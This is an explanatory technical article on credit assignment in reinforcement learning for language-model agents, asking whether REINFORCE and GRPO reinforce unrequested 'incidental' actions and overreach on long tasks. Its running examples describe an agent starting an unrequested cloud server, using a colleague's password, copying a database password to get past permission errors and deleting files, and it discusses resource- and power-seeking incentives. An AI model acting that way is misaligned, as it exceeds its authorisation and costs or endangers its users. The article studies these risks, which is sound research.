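# Credit assignment under sparse outcome rewards and the reinforcement of incidental agent actions

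## How a single reward at the end trains a whole sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI developers use it to turn language models into agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, reading files and calling other software. For many such tasks, the only score is a pass or fail at the end. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to that score. Common training methods for agents do little of this. They give every step of a successful attempt equal credit, including steps that did nothing useful and actions nobody requested. Whether this makes unrequested behaviour more common, and whether the effect grows as tasks get longer,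 depends first on how the training update is calculated.

Suppose an agent is asked only to fix a bug in a web application so that the failing tests pass. The agent reads some files, runs the tests, misreads an error message, edits the wrong function, undoes the edit, finds the right function and repairs it. After 40 steps the tests pass. At step 17, the agent also started a new server on the company's cloud account. The user never asked for a server and the repair did not use it, but it is still running and costing money when the agent reports that it has finished.

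The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. At step 17 the situation is everything the agent has read and written so far, and the policy might give a probability of 2% to starting a server and 30% to opening another file. The *trajectory* is the complete attempt, with everything the agent observed, wrote and did. Its length is the *horizon*, here 40 steps. The *outcome reward* is the single score at the end, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The tests cover the web application and nothing else, so an unwanted server costs the agent no reward. (A language model writes each step as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training algorithm works on those. For most purposes it is enough to think in steps.)

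### From a test result to a change in the model

Developers want a policy with a high expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\tau$ for a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. They cannot simply differentiate the reward, because it comes out of a test suite and a test suite has no derivative. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, goes through the standard way round this. The parameters affect the expected reward only by making some trajectories likelier than others. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is

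$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $T$ is the horizon. Each term of the sum is the direction of parameter change that most steeply raises the log-probability of that action in that situation. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so a successful attempt at the bug moves the model along all 40 directions added together, including the seventeenth, which raises the log-probability of starting a server.

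Methods that follow this recipe are policy gradient methods. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the name REINFORCE for the basic version. For an episode of $k$ steps with one reward $r$ at the end, the change to the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\sum_{t=1}^{k} e_t, \qquad e_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

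where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and $b$ is a baseline, of which more in a moment. Williams pointed out that a network can do this with one running total per parameter: it adds up the $e_t$ as the episode proceeds and multiplies the total by the reward when the reward arrives. That detail makes the coarseness of the method easy to see. By the time the tests pass, step 17 and the step that repaired the bug are already in the same sum. Williams found the episodic version especially slow in simulations, and put this down to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

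The baseline is a reference level that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Suppose the agent fixes this bug in a quarter of its attempts. With $b = 0$, a success makes every action in it more likely and a failure changes nothing. With $b = 0.25$, a success counts for +0.75 and a failure for −0.25, so failures now make the actions in them less likely. Williams proved that, for any baseline that does not depend on the action taken, the average update points towards higher expected reward. But the choice matters a great deal in practice, and Williams reported that a baseline that tracks recent rewards can greatly speed up learning.

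Subtracting a baseline gives a rough estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an outcome or action was than the average for that situation. For a single action the exact definition is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

with $Q(s,a)$ the expected reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ the expected reward in that situation before the agent has picked an action. If the agent at step 17 is equally likely to end up fixing the bug with or without the server, the server's true advantage is zero. Yet in a successful attempt the number that REINFORCE attaches to it is +0.75, the same as for the repair.

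### Comparing attempts with each other

A more refined method would estimate $V$ separately for each point in the trajectory. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training chat models on human ratings, does so with a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping that network. It takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. The model makes $G$ attempts, a checker scores each, and the advantage of token $t$ in attempt $i$ is

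$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Only the left-hand side contains $t$, so every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, which is called trajectory-level credit.

If the agent attempts the bug eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token in the two successes then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token in the six failures gets about −0.58. In the attempt with the server, the repair, the misreading of the error message, the edit that the agent had to undo, and the command that started the server all get +1.73. If all eight attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, and starting the server would be neither reinforced nor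 discouraged. Under GRPO, a successful attempt is therefore reinforced only if another attempt in the group fails.

The rest of the algorithm does not correct this. A clipping rule limits how far the algorithm can move a token's probability on one batch of attempts, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, but both apply regardless of which tokens contributed to the outcome. The original GRPO objective divides each attempt's total by the attempt's length, so with equal advantages, a token in a 100,000-token attempt gets a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token attempt.

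*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to school and competition mathematics, sampling 64 answers of at most 1,024 tokens for each question. Researchers who train agents then adopted the method, which *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a common foundation of their field. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that with this kind of training, "every single token gets upweighted" in the attempts that worked, including wrong turns.

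### One score for hundreds of steps

The same rule was less crude when attempts were short. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts the typical reply in early chat training at about 500 tokens. Training on hard mathematics problems raised this to 30,000 tokens or more. Agents now run for 10 to over 100 turns, each a message or command from the model followed by a response from the environment. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and each attempt still received only a single reward at the end.

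An outcome reward can rank a successful attempt above a failed one, but *TRACE* (2026) notes that it cannot separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same attempt. They can only be separated by comparing attempts, and a rare action leaves little to compare. If the agent starts a server in 2% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of eight contain no server, and nearly all the others contain exactly one. In the group with two successes, a single server start gets a push of +1.73 if its attempt passed and −0.58 if it failed, whether or not the server affected the result.

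Zhang notes that when all $T$ actions share one baseline, the variance of the total update grows in proportion to $T$, and concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse at 100 turns than in single-turn training. That figure is about right if noise is measured by its variance. Measured by the standard deviation, the ratio is ten times worse, which is still bad. Zhang also cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which agents trained this way converged on repetitive behaviour, and attributes this to updates too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. Repetition can have other causes, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

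More data does not always help. Zhang constructs an example in which the logs can't show whether an action helps or hurts, and the same reasoning applies to starting a server. Suppose a condition missing from the logs holds in half of all attempts, the agent starts a server exactly when it holds, and every attempt succeeds. The attempts with a server might have failed without one, in which case the server helps. Or they might have succeeded anyway, while a server would have made the others fail, in which case starting one is harmful on average. The logs are identical in both cases. To find out which is true, someone has to restore the state just before the server was or wasn't started, then run the task from there both with and without it. Step-level methods try to estimate that difference, or to approximate it with less computation.

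Uniform credit can reinforce unhelpful actions in successful attempts and penalize useful ones in failed attempts. For example, if an agent finds the faulty function but then ruins the repair with a typo, both actions receive −0.58.

### The hitchhiking argument

From here it is a short way to a worry about agents that do more than their users want. The worry is that useless actions hitchhike: they grow because they occur together with rewarded behaviour, without causing any reward themselves. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

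1. When an attempt succeeds, the update raises the probability of every action in its trajectory.
2. Some of those actions are unrequested and useless. Nobody asked for them, and they contributed nothing to the success.
3. So training makes unrequested, useless actions more common.
4. Longer trajectories contain more of these actions.
5. So overreach (actions beyond what the user asked for or authorised) rises with the horizon, even when the actions have no instrumental value, which is to say even when they do nothing to raise the chance of reward by making later steps easier.

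*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) warns that passing the final reward back to all steps may mistakenly reinforce redundant actions in successful attempts. *TRIAGE* (2026) states more firmly that standard GRPO reinforces redundant actions in such attempts, and even actions that set the task back. Both papers treat this almost as a given and use it to motivate better training methods. GRPO handles a pointlessly repeated search and a server that nobody wanted in exactly the same way, so if training increases one kind of waste, it should increase the other too.

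The weakest step in the hitchhiking argument is the inference that these actions become more common. The update pushes towards every action in a successful attempt, though some of the pushes interfere with each other because all actions share the model's parameters. It also pushes away from every action in a failed attempt, and stray servers turn up in those as well. Karpathy complained that the method is noisy, but noise alone would not make an action steadily more common. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learning systems turn feedback into better strategies, makes the optimistic case that the method will sometimes reinforce bad actions, but these errors should cancel out over time and leave the good actions ahead. Williams's theorem about the average update also supports this view. Anyone who defends the hitchhiking argument has to explain why the upward pushes on a useless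 action should outweigh the downward ones.

Longer tasks can contain more stray actions even if training never reinforced those actions. An agent that consistently takes one stray action every 40 steps will take about ten in a 400-step task. Training on long tasks is responsible only if it makes the agent more likely to take such an action at any given opportunity.

Overreach might also increase with task length because longer tasks give extra resources time to become useful. Chat models have mostly not sought extra resources, and one explanation is that their training episodes were too short to reward doing so: a server started halfway through a 500-token answer has no time to help. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that what matters is how far developers train on tasks long enough to give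 models an incentive to acquire resources and seek power, because these are useful steps towards almost any goal. Finding more overreach in agents trained on longer tasks would not by itself confirm this explanation if useless actions also multiply with length, because overreach would then rise whether or not the extra resources helped. The two explanations also call for different remedies. More accurate credit for each step would stop rewarding a server that did nothing, but it would more reliably reward a server that sped up the work.

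## Which actions count as incidental

An incidental action is one that nobody requested and that contributed nothing to the success of its trajectory. Anyone can check the first condition against the user's instructions, but the second requires a causal test. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) applies a standard one, from the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, to the decisions of reinforcement-learning agents. Under this test, a decision caused a success if it came before the success and the success would not have happened without it. Applying it to the server in the bug-fixing example means asking whether the tests would still have passed if the agent had done something else at step 17.

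An action is *inert* if the agent's chance of reward would have been the same without it, meaning that its advantage is zero, $A(s_t,a_t) = 0$. The definition uses chances because the agent picks its actions partly at random and machines fail unpredictably, so there is often no single answer to whether the agent would have been rewarded without the action.

*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) justifies reading the advantage this way. It defines an action's effect by comparing it with "what would have happened normally", and for the expected reward that comparison is exactly $Q - V$. The paper limits this claim to agents that can see everything relevant, since otherwise a hidden factor could influence both the action and the outcome. A coding agent can't see everything, but for such cases *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*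 (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) defines the situation as the whole history of observations, actions and rewards so far. For a language model, that history is enough to rule out such a hidden factor, because only the text in front of the model and random sampling determine its next action, so two attempts with identical text up to step 17 can differ at that step only by chance.

One wrinkle is that $V$ averages over everything the policy might do, including the action in question. Separating that action $a$ from the alternatives gives

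$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1-\pi(a \mid s)\bigr)\,\bigl[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,\text{not } a)\,\bigr]$$

where $Q(s,\text{not } a)$ is the expected reward when the policy picks something else. If the agent starts a server 2% of the time, the advantage is 98% of the real difference, and little is lost. If it always starts one, the advantage is zero whatever the server does. So an action is inert when the difference in the square brackets is zero, and a zero advantage is proof of that only while the policy still sometimes does otherwise.

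The alternative used for comparison also has to be sensible. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) lists three options: random actions, the choices of a fixed policy, and the choices of the current policy. Random commands in a company's cloud account would mostly do damage, so even creating an unneeded server would look helpful by comparison. The current policy is the right comparison here because it gives the alternatives the agent would actually have taken.

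### Contribution as a ratio

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, built a family of training methods on the same counterfactual, which they call counterfactual contribution analysis. Their contribution coefficient measures how much likelier an action makes a rewarding outcome. With one pass-or-fail reward at the end, it reduces to

$$w(s,a) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{P(a \mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

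which is the advantage divided by $V(s)$. The second form follows from Bayes' rule and looks backwards from the successes. Suppose that, in the situation at step 17, the agent starts a server 2% of the time. If servers also turn up at that step in 2% of the attempts that go on to succeed, the coefficient is zero. If they turn up in 3%, it is 0.5, and starting a server makes success half as likely again as usual. Finding servers in successful attempts is therefore no evidence that they help. They have to be more common there than among all attempts that reached the same situation.

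In a toy environment, an agent walks along a track where it can pick up a key at the first step. It then collects apples of varying value and reaches a door that opens onto a treasure if it has the key. Collecting apples contributes nothing to getting the treasure, so its coefficient for that reward is zero. With 100 steps between key and door, and with the true coefficients supplied, Meulemans and colleagues' method almost immediately learned to take the key. REINFORCE had not learned to do so consistently by the end of the experiment.

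An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, measures how much an action contributed to reaching a later *state* instead of a reward, which produces what Meulemans and colleagues call spurious contributions. If an agent finishes with the tests passing and a stray server running, it could hardly have reached that state without starting a server. The method therefore treats starting the server as essential, even if the tests would have passed without it. Meulemans and colleagues also proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a simplified version of hindsight credit assignment is identical to REINFORCE. An agent's transcript nearly meets this condition because it records every action. The outcome used to define an incidental action must therefore be only that the tests pass.

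In practice, researchers have to estimate the coefficients, and Meulemans and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can bias training. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate a related ratio. They show a language model the successful end state, compute the probability the model then assigns to each action, and divide it by the average over the steps of the same attempt. A middling score therefore means that a step looks typical of its attempt, but does not show that the step contributed nothing.

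### Useless once, useless on average

Being requested, being authorised and being useful are separate properties of an action. Most of what an agent does is not literally requested. A user who wants a bug fixed does not list the files to open, but the agent is still authorised to open them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) counts an action as overeager if it has an effect outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly allows, whether or not the task succeeds. An agent that uses a colleague's password to read the one error log that explains the bug has done something very useful but unauthorised.

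An action can be useful on average even if it does nothing in most attempts. Suppose an agent passes the tests in 25 out of 100 attempts without a spare server, and in 26 with one, because in one attempt the main machine crashes and the spare takes over. Someone who examines one of the 26 successes will almost always be right to conclude that the spare did nothing in that attempt. But starting the spare raises the chance of reward by one percentage point, so that action has a positive advantage.

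Mesnard and colleagues describe the distinction as "What would happen if" against "What would have happened if". The first question concerns an average over possible futures, while the second concerns one particular attempt with its luck held fixed. Their example is Alice, who plays badly in a football game that her strong teammate Megan wins for the team. Once Megan's strength is known, the win is little evidence that Alice played well. Li and colleagues argue that the advantage cannot capture the second question because it does not refer to any particular trajectory. The answer to the second question can differ between two runs of the same task. In a catapult puzzle in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), removing a deflector made one solution fail but did not affect another, because it launched the ball directly.

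For the question of what training strengthens, the average matters more, since an update that favours the spare server is doing its job. If spare servers multiply because they rescue one run in a hundred, nothing has hitchhiked. An incidental action in a successful attempt can thus be any of three things:

- inert, with an advantage of zero;
- costly, with a negative advantage, although this attempt succeeded anyway;
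- insurance, with a positive advantage, although this attempt turned out not to need it.

An action that protects against a possible failure has instrumental value. An action with zero advantage can also have large effects that cancel out on average. If starting a server makes one run in a hundred succeed and makes another fail by using up the account's quota, its advantage is zero, even though it decided the result in both of those runs.

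### Five hard cases

Suppose an agent copies a database before changing its structure, and the change succeeds. The unused backup still counts as insurance if the change could have failed and the agent would then have restored the copy before the attempt ended. The successful outcome does not alter this classification. *LAMB* (2026) likewise classifies redundant actions using only what the agent could have known beforehand. But if the tests run on a fresh database anyway, the backup is inert, even if it might be useful to the company later.

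Whether writing a note counts as incidental depends on whether the agent rereads it before the reward arrives. In a long attempt, early messages may drop out of the text that the model can still read, so a note that the agent rereads can help it complete the task. A note addressed to whoever does the next task can't affect this attempt's reward, which arrives before anyone reads the note. If files persist between attempts, the note may help the next attempt succeed, but the algorithm will then credit the actions of that next attempt rather than the writing of the note.

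Deleting a stray file has no effect on the expected reward if neither the build nor the tests read the file, and lowers it if they do. This reward doesn't account for harm to the user, so deleting an unread file has zero advantage even if it was the only copy of somebody's data.

Suppose an agent finds a database password, copies it into its notes and finishes the task without using it. The copy was insurance against permission errors if the agent would have tried the password on meeting one and the password would have worked. Otherwise the copy was inert. The classification depends on the agent's habits because $Q$ averages over what the current policy does next. It can therefore change during training. Copying passwords may be inert early on and become insurance once the agent has learned to use them to get past permission errors.

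Some incidental actions only use up time, such as listing the same directory twice. This has almost no effect when steps are unlimited, but training usually sets a limit. The experiments in *Learning from Environmental Feedback* stop an attempt after 50 steps in a text-based household game and after 30 in a simulated shop. If a wasted step delays everything after it by one step, attempts that would have succeeded on the last permitted step fail instead. If 2% of attempts would have succeeded on that step, one unnecessary listing lowers the success rate by two percentage points. Starting a useless server has the same effect, because it also takes a step.

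Some waste seems to have almost no effect on the outcome. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that removing restatements and padding from agents' reasoning while they worked had limited effect on their success at coding and tool-use tasks. The judge that selected the passages was not used to identify detours, because recognising a detour may require seeing what happens later in the run.

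### Why a log cannot settle it

Reports of real incidents usually make a weaker claim than inertness. *Let It Flow* (2025), for instance, describes unauthorised actions during training that were "not required for task completion". An action is not required if the agent has any chance of succeeding without it. It is inert if the chance of success is the same with or without it. If starting a second server to run tests in parallel raises the success rate from 25% to 40%, that action is not required, but it is not inert either.

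Even a close reading of the log can miss actions that helped. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, had an agent answer questions by searching Wikipedia, then deleted the documents it had read one at a time and reran the search from that point. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage identifying the governor as Linda Lingle didn't include her party, but it gave the agent the name to search for next. Over 23,322 observations, how useful a document looked on its own had almost no correlation with how much its removal mattered (−0.026). About 36% of the documents looked useless but helped, based on a combined measure of their effect on the answer, the next search and the number of turns. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for human investigators, because the model that rated each document was given only that document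 and the question. Someone with the full log would notice Lingle's name in the next search.

Another approach compares a run with other solutions to the same task. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) merged several passing solutions to each coding task into a map of successful routes, then scored other runs against it and flagged redundant steps and needless exploration. They classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs as lucky passes, which reached a correct repair through weak processes such as blind retries or missing checks. But a run can depend on a step that other solutions didn't need. For example, a blind retry is poor practice but may still be why the run passed.

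Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone labeling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the result just by reading it. They discuss failures, but the point applies equally to successes. Distinguishing the two requires rerunning the task with and without the action, as in Zhang's example.

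A single rerun without an action gives little evidence of whether that action was incidental. When *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first chosen action, the agent picked the same action at the next step in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it, so the result is a distribution of outcomes.

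That distribution should be compared with reruns that keep the original action, which serve as a placebo, and not with the original outcome. Suppose the bug-fixing attempt passed, but from step 17 the agent passes a quarter of the time with or without a server. Reruns without the server will average 0.25 against an observed 1, so the server will seem to have added 0.75 when it made no difference. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructed a four-step process in which comparing reruns with the original outcome always gives a step with no influence the same score as the decisive step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, rerun the agent five times with a replacement action and five times with the original one, and take the difference in success rates.

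Five reruns can reveal an action's large effect on success, but not that the action occasionally prevents a failure. Telling a 26% success rate from a 25% one takes roughly 30,000 reruns with the action and 30,000 without it, by the usual statistical standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Holding the random draws fixed across reruns reduces the noise and gives an inert step a measured effect of exactly zero, but a step that matters can also show zero. In Mahale's process the decisive step did so in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out. Reruns from a snapshot can also fail to repeat the draws if the snapshot omits the position of the random-number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored such snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools failed at random. The restored runs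 departed from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Adding the generator's position made all 24 match. No run's final score changed in this experiment, which used a fixed script in place of a model.

Removing one action at a time can also miss the combined effect of several actions. If the agent makes two backups and later needs one, removing either changes nothing, so neither gets credit, but removing both makes the attempt fail. Li and colleagues handle such cases with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an action's contribution over every combination of the others. This gives each backup half the credit.

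## What the update does on average to an action that changes nothing

The first premise of the hitchhiking argument, that a success raises the probability of every action in it, holds for any single attempt. The third premise, that training therefore makes such actions more common, is about thousands of attempts. In most of them the agent does something other than start a server at step 17, and those attempts also change the probability of starting one.

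A language model gives each possible action a score, its *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Raising one logit raises that action's probability and lowers all the others. Let $z$ be the server's logit in situation $s$, and $p$ its probability. Assume for now that training can adjust this logit separately from everything else in the model. Differentiating the log-probability of whatever the agent did gives

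$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s)}{\partial z} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the agent started a server} \\ -p & \text{if it did something else} \end{cases}$$

REINFORCE multiplies this by $R - b$, the reward minus the baseline. The agent starts a server with probability $p$ and then has an expected reward of $Q(s,\text{server})$. Otherwise its expected reward is $Q(s,\text{not server})$. The average push on the logit is therefore

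$$p(1-p)\bigl[Q(s,\text{server}) - b\bigr] - (1-p)\,p\,\bigl[Q(s,\text{not server}) - b\bigr] = p(1-p)\bigl[Q(s,\text{server}) - Q(s,\text{not server})\bigr]$$

The baseline cancels, and the difference left in the brackets is zero by definition for an inert action, so the average update to that action is exactly zero.

The derivation doesn't use a separate score for step 17. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. Even if every token has its own true reward that nobody can measure, a single score for the whole response, equal to the sum of those rewards, gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Their title overstates this result, since an estimate can be right on average and still be very noisy, as the Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* point out.

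The same algebra applies to rewards that arrive before the action. If the agent earned a point at step 10 for an earlier subtask, that point can't have depended on the server at step 17. *Extra Material*, part of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, proves that such a reward adds nothing to the action's expected update, even when the algorithm credits it to every action in the trajectory.

### A thousand attempts

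Suppose 1,000 attempts reach step 17, half of them pass, and the agent starts a server in 10% of them, independently of the result. The table shows how much each kind of attempt raises or lowers the logit for starting the server.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Push each, baseline 0.5 | Total | Push each, no baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, tests pass | 50 | +0.45 | +22.5 | +0.9 | +45 |
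| Server, tests fail | 50 | −0.45 | −22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No server, tests pass | 450 | −0.05 | −22.5 | −0.1 | −45 |
| No server, tests fail | 450 | +0.05 | +22.5 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline, the 50 pushes up from passing attempts with a server cancel the 50 pushes down from failing ones. Without a baseline, failures change nothing, but each of the 450 passing attempts without a server strengthens whatever the agent did instead, which makes the agent slightly less likely to use a server. Together, these 450 small pushes down exactly cancel the 50 large pushes up from passing attempts with a server.

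The average update to a useless step is zero even when successes are rare. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy gave the example of a maths problem that 3 attempts in 100 solve. If a useless step turns up in 10% of attempts, it will occur on average in 0.3 successes and 9.7 failures. With a baseline of 0.03, each success pushes the step up by 0.97 and each failure pushes it down by 0.03, so the total push is 0.291 in each direction and the two cancel. The wrong turns Karpathy complained about are usually harmful, because they use up time or lead the agent astray. Training therefore pushes them down on average, although it pushes them up in the attempts that succeed despite them.

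Small differences in usefulness do change the total. If 52 of the 100 attempts with a server pass instead of 50, and nothing else changes, the total without a baseline is 46.8 − 45 = +1.8. If only 48 pass, because starting the server sometimes uses up the last permitted step, the total is −1.8.

The zero result holds even when the baseline is badly wrong for the situation. GRPO's baseline is the average for the whole task, but by step 17 the agent may already have found the faulty function and have an 80% chance of passing. Take 1,000 attempts in that position, again with a server in 10% of them and a baseline of 0.5. Of the 100 attempts with a server, 80 pass and 20 fail, for a net push of +27 on the server's logit. Of the 900 without one, 720 pass and 180 fail, for a net push of −27 on the same logit. Servers get more reward than punishment here, but attempts without a server pass just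 as often, and strengthening those alternatives lowers the server's logit by the same amount.

An action's probability can change even when the average update to its logit is zero. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file 80% of the time, opens the right file 10% of the time, and starts a server 10% of the time, after which it faces the same choice again. Opening the right file leads to a pass 90% of the time, and opening the wrong one never does. Starting the server has zero advantage throughout training. As plain gradient updates shift probability from the wrong file to the right one, the server's probability rises to 15% when the two files are equally likely, returns to 10% when the right file reaches 80%, and then falls towards zero. The server becomes more likely at first because a common bad action becomes less likely, and this would happen whether or not servers had appeared in successful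 attempts.

### Training only on successes

In rejection sampling, developers collect many attempts, discard the failures, and train the model to imitate the successes. This method seems the most likely to make useless actions more frequent just because they appeared in successful attempts, since it never penalises anything.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what perfect imitation of the successes does to each action. Writing $\pi_0$ for the old policy and $\pi_+$ for the new one,

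$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

Meulemans and colleagues call this fraction the contribution coefficient. It is zero for an inert action, so the action's frequency does not change. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the agent starts a server in 50 of the 500 successes, so a model that imitates the successes will start one 10% of the time, as before. An action that lowers the chance of success becomes rarer, even though the model trains only on successful attempts. If the agent passes 25% of the time overall but 20% of the time after starting a server, a 2% habit of starting servers falls to 1.6%.

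Russo also proved that the policy's change in each situation, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, equals the variation in success rates between the available actions. The policy therefore does not change where the choice of action makes no difference to success. He gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. An agent that starts by choosing between them at random will, after imitating its successes, choose the better one 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. On this analysis, success-only training is more likely to leave a habit unchanged than to strengthen it. The result assumes exact imitation of unlimited data, and Russo mostly leaves open what happens with finite data and the approximations of a real neural network.

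### What the zero depends on

The zero result depends on three conditions. The action must be independent of success given the whole history up to that point. The attempts must come from the current policy, the one the algorithm is updating. And the model must be able to change the action's probability without changing anything else.

For a single model, random sampling ensures that an action with no effect on the outcome is also independent of it, but pooling data from different models can break this independence. If developers mix attempts from a strong model that often starts servers with attempts from a weak model that never does, the model will have started a server in a larger share of the successes than of all attempts. Russo notes that with such mixtures the situation has to include the full history.

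GRPO also departs from plain REINFORCE in several ways, each of which could in principle tilt the balance.

**Group averages.** The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, which shrinks each reward's distance from the baseline. An appendix to *REINFORCE++* (2025) puts the expected shrinkage at a factor of $1 - 1/N$ for a group of $N$ attempts, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the estimate further. This bias affects the size of the updates. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) gives an exact result for pass-or-fail rewards, leaving out clipping, length weighting and the penalty for departing from a reference model. The expected update is

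$$C(q)\,\nabla_\theta q$$

where $q$ is the success rate on the task and $C(q)$ is a positive number that depends on $q$ and the group size. Whatever leaves the success rate unchanged gets no push, however distorted $C$ may be. *SocialRL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training over several turns: GRPO keeps the direction of the policy gradient, apart from a correction that shrinks in proportion to one over the group size. For an inert action even small groups are harmless. GRPO computes the advantage from the rewards alone, and the rewards have the same distribution with or without the action.

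**Length normalisation.** The original GRPO divides by length, which could matter here because failures tend to be long. *InT* (2026) cites earlier work in which failed attempts at reasoning problems averaged 10,000 to 15,000 more tokens than successful ones. Suppose successes take 10,000 tokens and failures 20,000, so each token in a failure carries half the weight. In the example with 1,000 attempts, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1. Attempts with a server push the server's logit up by 45 and down by 22.5. Attempts without one push it down by 45 and up by 22.5, so the total is still zero.

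The balance shifts if the action itself makes the attempt longer. When the agent is bound to fail, extra tokens dilute the penalty, so a useless action that adds length is slightly strengthened. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this effect for long incorrect responses. When the agent is bound to succeed, the extra tokens dilute the reward, and the action is slightly weakened. Length normalisation can therefore strengthen a useless action, but it does so when the agent fails, whereas the hitchhiking argument predicts this when the agent succeeds. For a single command the effect is tiny: 100 tokens in an attempt of 100,000 change the weight by 0.1%. It matters more for long-winded habits. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation because, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning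 for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they inflate response lengths and distort the size of updates across questions of different difficulty.

Clipping has no effect on the first step on a fresh batch, because the old and new policies are identical. On later steps, it cancels further upward pushes on a token whose probability has already risen by more than, say, 20%, and further downward pushes on one whose probability has fallen that far. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) analyses the case where a coin flip decides whether a group's rewards are reversed. If the reward includes no other penalties, the expected push on a token is zero while its probability stays within the permitted range, and outside the range the expected push is back towards it. On average, clipping therefore restrains a useless action whose probability has left the range.

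Clipping can still change the policy as a whole. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the reward is unrelated to the actions, only the clipping terms remain in its formula for how spread out the model's choices become. Clipping the increases in token probability tends to concentrate probability on tokens that are already common. That could favour an established useless habit over a rare one, regardless of which attempts had succeeded. The size of the distortion depends on how far the policy moves on each batch. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the probability that clipping is active by $\sqrt{2\kappa}/\delta$, where $\kappa$ is the average KL divergence between the old and new policies (a measure of how much they differ)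 and $\delta$ is the width of the clipping range. With $\kappa = 0.0002$ and $\delta = 0.2$, clipping affects at most 10% of sampled actions.

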